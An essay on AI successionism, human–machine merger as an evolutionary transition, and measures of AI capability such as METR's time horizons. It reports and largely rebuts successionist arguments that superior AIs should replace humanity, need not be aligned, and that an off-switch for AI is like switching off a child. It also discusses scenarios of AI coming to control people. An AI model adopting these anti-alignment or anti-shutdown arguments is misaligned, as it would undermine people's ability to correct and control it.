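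Moravec himself moved between the ideas of replacement and merger. He wrote in 1994 that humanity would have produced "a worthy successor" or transformed itself, depending on your point of view. In *After Life* he imagined an operation that would let people join the machines. A robot surgeon scans a thin layer of the patient's brain, writes a program that does the same work, lets the patient test it with a button, and then removes the layer. The surgeon repeats this until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a computer, and the old body dies. Philosophers disagree about whether the patient would survive this or merely leave a copy. Even a survivor might not remain the same person for long, because Moravec expected such minds to share memories until they mostly remembered other people's experiences. A merger that extensive could be very hard to tell from a replacement. *No Loyalty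 to DNA* (Leithauser, 1989), a review of *Mind Children*, suggested that individuals would escape death but humanity as we know it would vanish.

The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects to using the term only for people who welcome separate machines as humanity's successors. Torres argues that many people in Silicon Valley reject such successors but still want transformed versions of themselves to replace the biological species. For people who don't want to be transformed, the result might be much the same either way.

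In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession to AI, or to people augmented by AI, is inevitable. He gave four reasons: nobody can make humanity act with a single will, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He made the same points in a talk covered in the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

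Patel accepted all four, but I think two of them are too strong to support the word "inevitable".

Governments with very different aims agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Power also depends on who owns things, who commands armies and who can get others to cooperate, and the cleverest people are rarely in charge. Humans dominate chimpanzees, which supports Sutton's argument if the gap between machines and people becomes that wide. But this dominance comes from language, numbers and accumulated knowledge as well as from individual intelligence. Succession is a serious possibility, but these four points don't show that it is certain.

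Sutton also told Patel that machines mark a transition from replicators to designed things. Plants, animals and people are replicators, which can make more of themselves without understanding how they work. He expects us to understand the intelligence we design, and expects designed machines to design others, perhaps without any replication. If so, his next stage would continue a trend but not evolution by natural selection, which needs copies that vary and resemble their parents. Today's large AI models also fit his description of replicated things fairly well, since anyone with the files can copy them but their makers understand only part of how they work.

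### Does evolution have a direction?

Kurzweil describes evolution as a process of creating patterns of increasing order. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould denied that evolution has any such general drive. In *Full House* (1996), he accepted that the most complex organisms have become more complex since life began, but argued that this was because the first organisms were about as simple as living things can be. Their descendants had almost no room to become simpler, so even random change would make some of them more complex. Gould compared this to a drunkard staggering at random along a pavement between a wall and a gutter. The drunkard is equally likely to step either way, but he always ends up in the gutter because the wall stops him on the other side.

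Most life has stayed simple. Bacteria were the typical form of life three billion years ago and, in Gould's view, still are. Many parasites have lost organs that their free-living ancestors had. If selection favoured complexity in general, lineages that begin well above the minimum complexity should gain it more often than they lose it. Gould cited Daniel McShea's study of mammal backbones, which found no such tendency. Theodore Modis, a physicist whose work on milestones Kurzweil used, disagrees. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he writes that it is generally accepted that complexity increases with evolution, and compares humans and other animals with worms and bacteria. Gould did not dispute what this comparison shows, which is that complex organisms appeared.

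The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris gives a better reply, which is that evolution often reaches the same solution more than once. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, evolved camera-like eyes separately. Intelligence may be another solution that evolution tends to find. But as far as we know, only one species on Earth has ever built computers, and we can't judge from one case how likely that was.

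Gould's argument does not show that machines will stop improving, because people want better machines and work to build them, and nothing similar drove the evolution of bacteria. The forecast therefore has to rest on what engineers, companies and machines can do, with little support from three billion years of biological evolution.

### The milestones on Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil's evidence for a single accelerating process is a graph of major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots how many years ago each event happened against how many years passed before the next one. With both axes in powers of ten, the points fall close to a straight line. To show that he had not picked events to fit the line, Kurzweil combined fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Modis grouped the events on such lists into 28 clusters,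 and these gave much the same line.

Using many lists removes the quirks of each compiler, but not their shared bias toward the recent past, which people know more about and give more room. Modis raised this problem himself in 2012, after someone told him that Facebook was as important as the internet and belonged on his list. He doubted that Thomas Edison would have agreed, or that anyone would remember Facebook in a thousand years.

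The graph makes this bias look like a law. Suppose a historian lists one event from 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps between them are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so each gap is nine-tenths of the time since the earlier event. On Kurzweil's axes these points form a straight line. A historian in 1500 who listed events in the same way would have drawn the same line, with the acceleration leading up to 1500.

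Modis now replies that the greatest milestones, such as the domestication of fire, are unlikely to fade from memory. He adds that his forecasts depend mostly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten anything so important. These points reduce the concern about forgetting, but people may still overrate recent events. His latest data also include 25 milestones from ChatGPT, which he checked and edited. Since ChatGPT learned from human writing, it probably shares this bias.

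### Whether growth levels off

Modis accepts much of Kurzweil's data but draws a different curve through it. An exponential curve multiplies by the same factor in every equal step and never stops. A logistic curve, or S-curve, starts in almost the same way and then flattens:

f(x) = M / (1 + e^(−a(x − x₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, a sets how steep the curve is, and x₀ is the halfway point. At 10 per cent of its ceiling, the S-curve is only 10 per cent below the exponential it started out on, which is easy to miss in rough data. At 50 per cent, it is half as high as the exponential. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) fitted both curves to milestones that Kurzweil had used and found that the S-curve was at 50.1 per cent of its ceiling in 1990. If that fit is right, the turning point has already passed.

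But Modis's measure of complexity depends on the dates of his milestones. He assumes that all his main milestones are equally important, and defines importance as the complexity a milestone adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added is then one divided by the gap in years. He uses his curve to predict that AI, which he dates to 2023, will add 0.035 units. One divided by 0.035 is about 29, so he expects the next comparable milestone around 2052.

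Modis had previously forecast a milestone for about 2033 and named AI as one candidate. When the milestone came ten years early, the gap after the internet, which his 2002 list dated to 1995, shrank from 38 years to 28. By his formula, the internet therefore added about a third more complexity, even though the internet itself had not changed. The shape of the curve also depends on a handful of points. He acknowledges that everything before the Renaissance fits a pure exponential.

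*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a study of how people predict long-term technological change, argues that faith in S-curves deserves as much scrutiny as faith in exponentials. It also reports Kurzweil's reply to Modis that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. Kurzweil is right that this is the important disagreement. Nothing physical can grow exponentially for ever, but the singularity could still happen if machine ability levels off far above human ability. The milestones don't show where it will level off.

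### What machines would inherit from us

Both Moravec and Sutton describe machines as our offspring. Children inherit genes from their parents and usually learn from them too. Machines get no human genes, but they could still be our offspring, because culture can also carry inheritance. A more useful test is how different a machine would be if people had been different. A language model trained on our writing would be very different. AlphaZero was given the rules of chess, which people invented, but it learned to play them by playing against itself, so it would probably play much the same chess if no grandmaster had ever lived.

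Sutton wants future machines to be more like AlphaZero. In a talk at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, reported by Hu Hanyan (2026) in the Chinese news report *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton*, he said that real superintelligence must break completely with human preconceptions. An agent should find things out for itself, as a baby does, from its actions, observations and rewards, and should set its own intermediate problems. He thought this might take another five, ten or even twenty years. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he was less hostile to human knowledge and said that prior knowledge and learning should work together. But he expected future robots to get their prior knowledge mainly by copying earlier robots.

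If this works, machines will inherit a lot from one another but fairly little from us. The comparison with a baby also leaves out the hunger, fear and tendency to become attached to caregivers that babies are born with. These traits evolved in ancestors who depended on one another. A machine has no such ancestors, and its designers choose its rewards. So Sutton's advice on building machines makes his description of them as offspring less convincing.

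Sutton told Patel that whether we regard AIs as our offspring is a choice. Adoption shows that people can choose kinship without shared genes, and perhaps we could choose it with machines. But calling a machine a child doesn't give it our values. Patel pointed out that kinship would not be enough anyway, since we would be alarmed if future generations of humans were Nazis. He wanted AI to have something like the honesty and integrity that parents try to teach. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. Patel thought not, but added that this doesn't stop parents from giving their children a good education.

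### Whether the next stage would be good

Even if machines are the next stage of evolution, it does not follow that we should want them to replace us. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers pass from what is to what ought to be without explaining the step. Thomas Henry Huxley, one of Darwin's strongest defenders, made a similar point in 1893 when he observed that thieves and murderers follow nature as much as philanthropists do. A new stage of evolution can be a disaster for those it replaces, as it was when the asteroid that struck Earth 66 million years ago wiped out most dinosaurs and made room for mammals.

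Successionists, who think it would be acceptable or good for machines to replace humanity, sometimes go from calling this change inevitable to welcoming it without showing that it would be good. In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, Sutton writes that we can regard AI as an inevitable stage in the history of the universe, and that if we do, we should embrace it. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil calls the exponential growth of intelligence part of our destiny and dismisses the idea that human beings are fine as they are as misplaced nostalgia. But inevitable things can be bad. Kurzweil himself doesn't think we should embrace death, even though it has been inevitable so far.

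The successionist needs a separate claim about what is valuable. Sutton offers one in a *Wall Street Journal* article, quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, when he says there is nothing sacred about human DNA. This is a good reply to those who think only human biology matters. If a machine could love, suffer and enjoy music, it would be hard to say why its material should count against it. But intelligence alone does not show that a machine can do any of these things. Leithauser noticed that Moravec introduced "pleasure" and "pain" as names for signals in a robot's software, then dropped the quotation marks and wrote as if robots had the feelings. If they don't, a universe full of his robots might contain great discoveries and nobody to enjoy them. And even if machines do have valuable lives, we could welcome them without giving up our own. To justify replacement, the successionist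 must also claim that people are interchangeable, so that a better life elsewhere makes up for the loss of this one, which few of us would accept about our friends.

Sutton also appeals to fairness. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his argument that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. In the *Wall Street Journal* article, he asks whether parents would want a button that turns off a child who does the wrong thing. Moravec had already answered the charge of slavery by arguing that enslaving a human takes force because humans have other needs, whereas engineers can build a robot that enjoys serving. His answer is not entirely reassuring, since we would probably object to breeding contented human servants. If machines can have interests of their own, Sutton is right that we should take those interests seriously. But owing machines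 decent treatment would not oblige us to let them take over, just as parents who owe their children a great deal may still stop a grown child from killing them.

Other successionists appeal to the possible moral superiority of AI. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. According to Vox, successionists think AIs could become our moral superiors, so it would be wrong to hold them down or even to align them with human values. But at present people can only judge whether a successor is worthy by their own values, and if those values are too poor to guide an AI, they are also too poor to judge it. It is also odd to expect a morally superior being to want the world if that meant our extinction, since refusing might be a sign of its superiority.

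*The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that successionism appeals to AI builders who fear that their work is dangerous because it gives them a story in which they are heroes and the future is good. This may well be true of some people, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. The essay notes that less radical beliefs, such as the belief that it is better for the good guys to build AI first, can serve the same purpose.

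On the other side, the philosopher Bernard Williams defended a basic loyalty to humanity. In "The Human Prejudice", he imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the world would be better without us. He thought that people who heard the aliens' case could reasonably ask one another which side they were on. People have used similar appeals to loyalty to excuse cruelty to animals and to other groups of humans, but refusing to be replaced is much easier to defend than mistreating outsiders. Sutton wants us to avoid feeling entitled to a good future just because we were here first. He is probably right that no generation should dictate the distant future, but that does not justify removing the people who are here now.

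Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people, which may be the most important condition. A merger could meet it if people who refused an implant could still live decent lives. Replacement almost certainly could not, because every person alive would have to agree, and nobody can consent to extinction on behalf of a child. Sutton also observed, correctly, that most people have never had much influence over governments or nuclear weapons, but this does not mean they agree to lose the control they still have. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with someone building AI at a large laboratory, who saw no alternative to permanent human disempowerment under a superintelligence that he hoped would be benevolent. He said he did not prefer this outcome, but that it was better than everyone dying. Even he had not consented to it in any strong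 sense, and most of the people it would affect had not been asked.

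## The view that humans and machines could become one evolving unit

A person who merged with a machine, as Kurzweil expects people to do, would not necessarily belong to a new unit of evolution. Someone whose brain worked closely with a computer could still have ordinary children, who would need computers of their own. In what evolutionary biologists call a transition in individuality, separate entities become parts of a new unit that reproduces as a whole, and natural selection then acts on the whole. Paul Rainey, of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Germany, has argued since 2023 that people and AI could go through such a transition. His argument combines Butler's two views, because AI would start as something people made for their own use and could end up in charge of them.

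### How separate organisms became one

All animals, plants and fungi consist of eukaryotic cells, which keep most of their DNA in a nucleus. These cells descend from two microbes that once lived apart, a bacterium and an archaeon (a member of another ancient group of single-celled organisms). The bacterium's descendants are mitochondria, which can no longer survive on their own. Multicellular life began differently, when cells stayed together after dividing.

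In *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, the biologist David Queller calls unions of relatives fraternal and unions of unlike partners egalitarian. Relatives gain from greater numbers, and their kinship limits conflict. Unlike partners gain because each can do something the other can't, but only their dependence on each other keeps them from exploiting the arrangement. A union of people and AI would be egalitarian in this sense.

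Cooperation alone does not make a new individual. Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, give the example of biofilms, in which microbes live packed together but later disperse and settle with new partners. Because the partners do not pass into the next generation together, selection cannot act on the film as a whole. Wilmsen and Kost also distinguish an organism, which is a working body, from an individual that can evolve. A mule is an organism, but it is sterile and founds no lineage. According to *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, the parts in a completed transition also lose the ability to reproduce independently.

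### A law that would make AI hereditary

It is hard to explain how transitions begin, because selection can improve the way groups reproduce only if groups already reproduce and have offspring that resemble them. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that the environment can make groups reproduce at first, which he calls ecological scaffolding. He imagines a pond where mats of microbes grow around separate reeds. When a mat gets too heavy and sinks, cells from another mat drift over and start a new one on the empty reed. Mats now have parents and offspring because the reeds stand apart, even though the cells have not evolved any way of making mats reproduce.

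Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell ran an experiment for the article with two strains of a bacterium that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. They filled 60 small wells with equal mixtures of the two, which look yellow. Every 48 hours they kept the 30 yellowest communities and used each to start two new ones from samples of about 100 cells. Yellow communities persisted through all 35 rounds. When they instead chose the 30 survivors at random, green cells took over every community because they grow faster.

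So selection among communities can overcome selection within them, at least while the sorting of communities continues. Rainey expects the red and green cells to eventually need each other, though the experiment doesn't show this. He cites mathematical models in which the partners evolve interactions that keep offspring communities like their parents even after the sorting stops.

Rainey's scaffold for people and AI is a law that would require everyone to have an AI device. When someone had a child, the contents of the parent's device, including what it had learned from its user, would have to be put onto a new device for the child. The devices would then reproduce along with people, without anyone putting AI into human DNA. Rainey thinks inheritance from one parent would probably work best. Mitochondria normally come from one parent, and he argues that if they came from both, the two sets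 could compete in ways that harm the offspring.

Families could hand down hammers under a similar law, but Rainey gives AI special importance because it learns from its user and responds immediately, so the two can keep adapting to each other. He also worries that a government or religious group could control the copying and add algorithms that push every family's behaviour in the direction it wants.

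He called this kind of transition "imminently realizable". That is true of the technology, since copying files is easy. But a society would also have to pass the law and enforce it for generations, which is much harder.

### A single AI spread through society

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Michael Hochberg (2025) consider a much less personal kind of AI. It spreads through the whole of society and does not replicate, but works as a unit, advising people and mediating between them. In the extreme case, AI would become an information centre that coordinates human memory, behaviour and decisions, while people supply bodies, energy and reproduction.

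The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists early signs that humans and machines could become one evolving unit: AI's influence on people's choice of partner, careers and access to education, and their growing reliance on it for memory and decisions. The paper calls the idea "still speculative". These signs are real, but they show dependence, and people can depend completely on a technology, as city residents do on piped water, without reproducing together with it.

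Selection also requires variation among units, which a single worldwide system does not provide. Bownds (2025), in a commentary with the same title as the article, suggests that competition between cultures could become competition between cultures combined with their own AI. That would provide variety, but Rainey argued in 2023 that human societies don't produce offspring societies the way beehives produce new hives. One society may expand and replace another, but he compares this to grey squirrels replacing red squirrels in Britain, which does not make a population of squirrels into an individual.

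Rainey and Hochberg point out that their comparison with the eukaryotic cell has a weakness, because the two microbes were independent lineages before they joined, whereas people built AI. Rainey wrote his next article about this difference.

### Tools, language and contagious cancers

Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, asks whether a lineage could itself produce a new component and then start to reproduce together with it. "Autogenic" means self-generated. To work out what this would require, he compares AI with other things that living lineages have produced.

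Tools and language are human products that people pass on and change. Both have altered the course of human evolution, but neither has combined with people to form a new individual.

Contagious cancers are an example of a product escaping its maker. A few tumours in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish began as an animal's own cells and now spread from one animal to another. They mutate and undergo selection as separate lineages, and they harm their hosts. An autogenic transition would need a product that is hereditary, as these tumours are, but reproduces along with its maker. Rainey's nearest precedent comes from microbial experiments, in which mutant cells that exploited a simple group could, under the right conditions, seed new groups.

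Language is a difficult case for Rainey because it seems to closely match what he asks of AI. Children usually get their first language from the people who raise them, and they need it to develop normally. The difference may be how faithfully parents pass on their own version. Neighbouring families speak almost alike, and the children of immigrants often grow up speaking like their classmates, so there is little variation between families for selection to act on. AI would be a better candidate than language only if it differed from family to family and children received their parents' version.

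### Rainey's three routes

The 2026 article describes three ways in which AI could become part of human evolution:

1. AI systems last for a long time without reproducing, and people's reproductive success comes to depend on how well they fit in with them.
2. AI lineages reproduce and vary on their own, and form lasting partnerships with people.
3. Parents pass AI on to their children, as under the law Rainey imagined in 2023.

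AI systems that last but don't reproduce do not form one evolving unit with humans. They may affect which people have the most children, but human–AI pairs don't produce new human–AI pairs. Rainey thinks that today's large language models broadly fit this description, since developers retrain and update them and the models don't reproduce independently. He allows for a borderline case in which institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction with particular AI systems, though even then only the humans would have descendants.

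AI lineages that reproduce could combine with people to form new individuals if the two became reliably linked. This would require evolvable AI, and such AI might develop interests that conflict with ours. Rainey expects the partnership would then need policing, sanctions or the freedom to choose another partner, as many biological partnerships do.

Symbionts, organisms that live in or on a host, tend to benefit their hosts more when they pass from parent to offspring. In the models in *Transmission, relatedness, and the evolution of cooperative symbionts*, this is mainly because the symbionts within one host are then more closely related. If AI lineages behaved similarly, a single line of AI passed down from the parents would probably serve a household better than programs from many competing lines.

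Rainey considers humans paired with AI that they pass to their children the clearest candidate for a single evolving unit. A child would receive both the human and the AI parts of the partnership from the previous generation, so partnerships could vary, reproduce and resemble their parents.

### Whether children would inherit the partnership

The breeder's equation, which predicts how far selection will shift a trait in one generation, shows how much depends on inheritance:

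R = h²S

The selection differential, S, is how far the parents of the next generation exceed the average of their own generation. Heritability, h², is the share of that advantage that appears in their children. The response, R, is the change in the average from one generation to the next. If heritability is close to zero, the response is too, however strong the selection (Walsh, 2016). Geneticists usually apply the breeder's equation to genes, but *An exact form of the breeder's equation* defines heritability by how far the offspring's traits follow those of their parents, so inheritance through a device can also count.

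Suppose we could score how well each person and their AI work together. In this invented example, the average score is 100, and the pairs whose human members become parents average 110, so S is 10. If every child receives the same current commercial model, the children do not inherit the coupling that gave their parents the advantage. Heritability is therefore 0, the response is 0 × 10 = 0, and the children average 100. If the children instead receive AI that keeps much of what it learned with their parents, and heritability is 0.5, the response is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the children average 105.

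The zero depends on the assumption that the whole advantage came from the coupling. If the parents were unusually patient or clever, their children might inherit those traits and the average could rise a little, but only the human half would have passed anything on. A better commercial model could also raise everyone's score to 150 within a week, but none of that rise would be a response to selection.

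### Slow generations and fast models

"Success" in this equation means having more children. Someone who makes a fortune with the help of AI but has no children adds nothing to the next generation's average. In many countries, people with more education have had fewer children, so people who work well with AI may not have more children either.

The process would also be very slow. If each generation took 25 to 30 years and gained 5 points, a 25-point gain would take 125 to 150 years. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a model that a baby received at birth would be long obsolete by the time the baby had children.

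Rainey partly answers this, because under his law the contents of an old device are copied onto a new one. A family's record of its dealings with AI could move from model to model, much as photographs move from phone to phone. But the record would have to keep shaping how each new model behaves. The more of its behaviour a model gets from its developer, the less a child's partnership with it will resemble the parents'. Millions of households use the same few models, so these partnerships vary little between families to begin with.

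No country has a law like the one Rainey describes. He points out that parents already pass on phones, apps and subscriptions, but a child can abandon all of these at any time. His claims have become more cautious since 2023. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026) explains that his latest article sets out how people could recognise a transition and does not predict one. No transition is happening now under the conditions he sets.

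Biology gives little help in estimating the odds of a future union of humans and machines. Multicellular life evolved many times, but the eukaryotic cell apparently arose only once. Biologists often infer from this that such an event is improbable. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that there are other explanations, such as an environment that was unsuitable until late in Earth's history. Neither explanation is much use for predicting a union that a government could order.

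People and AI may still become one individual in a sense that does not require offspring. Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2025), in *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, built a mathematical model of a person, a chatbot and the person's surroundings, and found that the person and the chatbot could form a single individual by a measure of shared information.

In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) distinguishes evolving together from thinking together, and thinking together is closer to the extended mind. He lists five levels of integration, from using AI as a tool to sharing a system of memories and ideas that both can draw on and revise. He considers the strongest level "not established". If Kurzweil's merger reached that level but the children had to start again, the merged person would, like a mule, function as a whole but have no descendants of its kind.

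### Firms that copy themselves

Businesses could evolve without waiting for new human generations. They vary and compete, but they rarely reproduce. Schönfeldt explains in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations* that training people and transferring an organisation's structure takes too many resources. AI agents could make this possible with few resources, because they can learn how a firm works and then be copied with that knowledge.

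Rainey applies the idea to firms in his 2026 article. If a portable AI system held all of a firm's routines, knowledge, and training and decision-making methods, the owner could copy it elsewhere and hire new people to work with it. The new firm would resemble its parent. Competition would then favour the firms that most reliably produce others like themselves, and these firms would probably hire, train and keep people according to how well they follow the AI's routines.

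This is the most plausible of Rainey's examples, since it needs no new law and could happen as fast as businesses grow. Franchises already come close to it, although head office usually decides where to open the next branch, and branches do not produce new branches themselves. But the employees probably would not be part of the new individual. They would have children outside the firm, and a new firm would hire unrelated people, so by Wilmsen and Kost's standard, people and AI would not pass into the next generation together. The lineage would consist of copied AI systems and business methods, and people would be a resource it needs from its environment. That might be worse for the employees than a true union, because a firm could replace them without harming its lineage.

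### Which partner would be in control

Rainey warns that the partner that starts a transition may not end up controlling it. In the eukaryotic cell, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the whole cell. The bacterium became the mitochondrion, lost most of its genes and now supplies energy under the nucleus's control. If selection acted on human–AI partnerships, it would favour whatever arrangement left the most offspring partnerships, regardless of which partner had built the other. People could therefore end up controlled by AI, much as the mitochondrion is controlled by the nucleus.

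The mitochondrion is a good precedent for an unequal union, but a weaker one for the partner that began the union losing control. In 2023 Rainey left open whether one microbe engulfed the other or was invaded by it, so we do not know which one started the process. His warning holds either way, because having made AI would not protect people once selection acted on humans and AI together.

In the Max Planck Institute's 2025 release, Hochberg says that such a change would not necessarily be threatening, since many transitions led to more complex and stable forms of organisation even though the parts lost their autonomy. But a stable whole can still be bad for its parts. A healthy body kills large numbers of its own cells, which matters little because cells have no hopes or plans. Rainey wrote in 2023 that a human society organised like a beehive would be "truly horrific" to people alive today.

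Both biologists want people to guide the process. They hope that studying past transitions will help people cooperate with AI while keeping their agency, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). People would need to use that knowledge early, because a partner that can no longer live or reproduce alone, like the mitochondrion, cannot leave.

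## How much human skill machines have taken over

Both the successor view and the merger view expect machines to acquire human skills, and some versions expect them to acquire all of them. "Taking over" a skill can mean several things:

- a machine can do the task;
- it does the task reliably and cheaply enough to be worth using;
- people hand the task over to it;
- people lose the ability to do the task themselves.

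A machine can be able to do a task decades before it replaces the people who do it. Push-button lifts existed before 1900, but large American office buildings kept their lift operators until the 1950s. People may also keep a skill after machines can do the task, as many calculator owners can still multiply.

### Moravec's flooded landscape

*When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (Moravec, 1998) compares human abilities to a landscape that growing computer power is slowly flooding. Higher ground represents skills at which people have a greater advantage over computers. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and walking, hand–eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. The water began to cover the lowlands around 1950, when human calculators and record clerks started to lose their jobs, and it had reached the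 foothills when Moravec was writing. At that rate, he expected it to cover the peaks within another half-century.

He was right about the foothills. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the late 1990s. In October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released mathematical results from an internal AI model, including many formal proofs that a computer can check, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). But part of one peak, social interaction, flooded early. Chatbots could hold a long and sensible conversation, which is a large part of that skill, years before any robot could tidy a stranger's kitchen. A single water level is also misleading, because the same model can do expert work on one task and fail at another that people find easier.

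Moravec had explained in *Mind Children* why he put movement so high. It was fairly easy to make computers do as well as adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This contrast is now called Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution had improved our ancestors' senses and muscles over hundreds of millions of years, so we perceive and move well without noticing how difficult it is. Abstract reasoning is recent, and he thought we are not very good at it.

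The work of the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi suggested a different prediction about which skills would stay human. He wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". We recognise a friend's face among thousands, for example, but can't explain how. The economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox in 2014. If a programmer has to write down every step of a task, nobody can program a skill whose steps are impossible to state. Autor used this to explain why computers had taken over routine work such as bookkeeping but not jobs that need judgement or common sense.

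With machine learning, engineers no longer have to tell a program how to do a task. To train a program to recognise faces, they give it many labelled photographs. The program starts with millions of adjustable numbers and uses them to guess the label of each photograph. A training procedure then works out which small changes to those numbers would have made the guess more accurate, and makes them. After enough rounds, the program can recognise faces.

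To learn, a program needs either examples to copy or a score to improve. A computer can check a chess result or a formal proof almost instantly, so a program can practise millions of times and keep what works. Nobody can score a choice of research topic that quickly, because its value may take years to become clear. The obstacle Polanyi identified, that people cannot describe many of their skills, has therefore been partly replaced by the difficulty of checking some kinds of work.

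Robots also lack training data. The internet contains an enormous amount of text but very few recordings of what a hand feels as it turns a stiff tap, and a robot that learns by trial and error breaks things. Machines can now handle perception and movement where the task is narrow and data is plentiful. Driverless taxis, for example, carry paying passengers in several American and Chinese cities. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it did not always succeed on the first try. Robots still cannot match the range of physical work that a plumber or a nurse does in an ordinary day. Moravec's paradox therefore describes the state of machines in 2026 rather well, though a shortage of data may explain it as much as evolution does.

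### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the model takes. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve has this form:

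p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

In early 2025, the best public model had a time horizon of about an hour. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. If that continued for another year, the time horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

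METR needed the new tasks because the old ones were no longer hard enough for the models. The previous set, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and used estimates for the rest. It warned that time horizons above 16 hours on this set were unreliable.

The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a blogger writing as ErnestScribbler reanalysed the data, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the differences between individual people, would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62.

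A doubling of the time horizon is also hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, whereas difficulty rises steadily with length beyond that. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) makes the broader point that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way a thermometer does. A model with ten times the time horizon can do tasks ten times as long, but it isn't necessarily ten times as capable.

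Even people close to the measurements find them hard to predict. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher recalls guessing a median time horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for a new model, which made the guess look far too low. But METR's November figure of 27 hours is quite close to the guess, though the comparison is rough because the tasks were different.

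### From test tasks to ordinary work

A success rate of 50 per cent is useful for measuring progress, but it is too low for work such as running a payroll. Suppose a model has a time horizon of 27 hours and β is 1, a round number chosen for illustration. By the formula, it would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. METR doesn't publish time horizons for 99 per cent because measuring them would take many more tasks. Its tests of GPT-5, a model from 2025 with a time horizon of just over two hours, also show that failures are not purely random. Among tasks near that length, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Such a model is more useful than one that fails at random, provided its users know which tasks it can do reliably.

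METR's tasks are also better defined than most jobs, with full instructions and a clear test of success. The people METR times have never seen the project, and an employee who knows it would often be much faster. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelance contractor.

OpenAI has measured how often AI agents complete the work its researchers delegate to them. In October 2026, the agents completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to The Rundown AI. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Some of this improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents did well on 79 per cent of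 checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

These figures are well below what one would expect from a model with a time horizon of 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with extrapolations of METR's measurements. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents could do, and 41 times as long as those Google's could. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's agents could do tasks of about 12 minutes.

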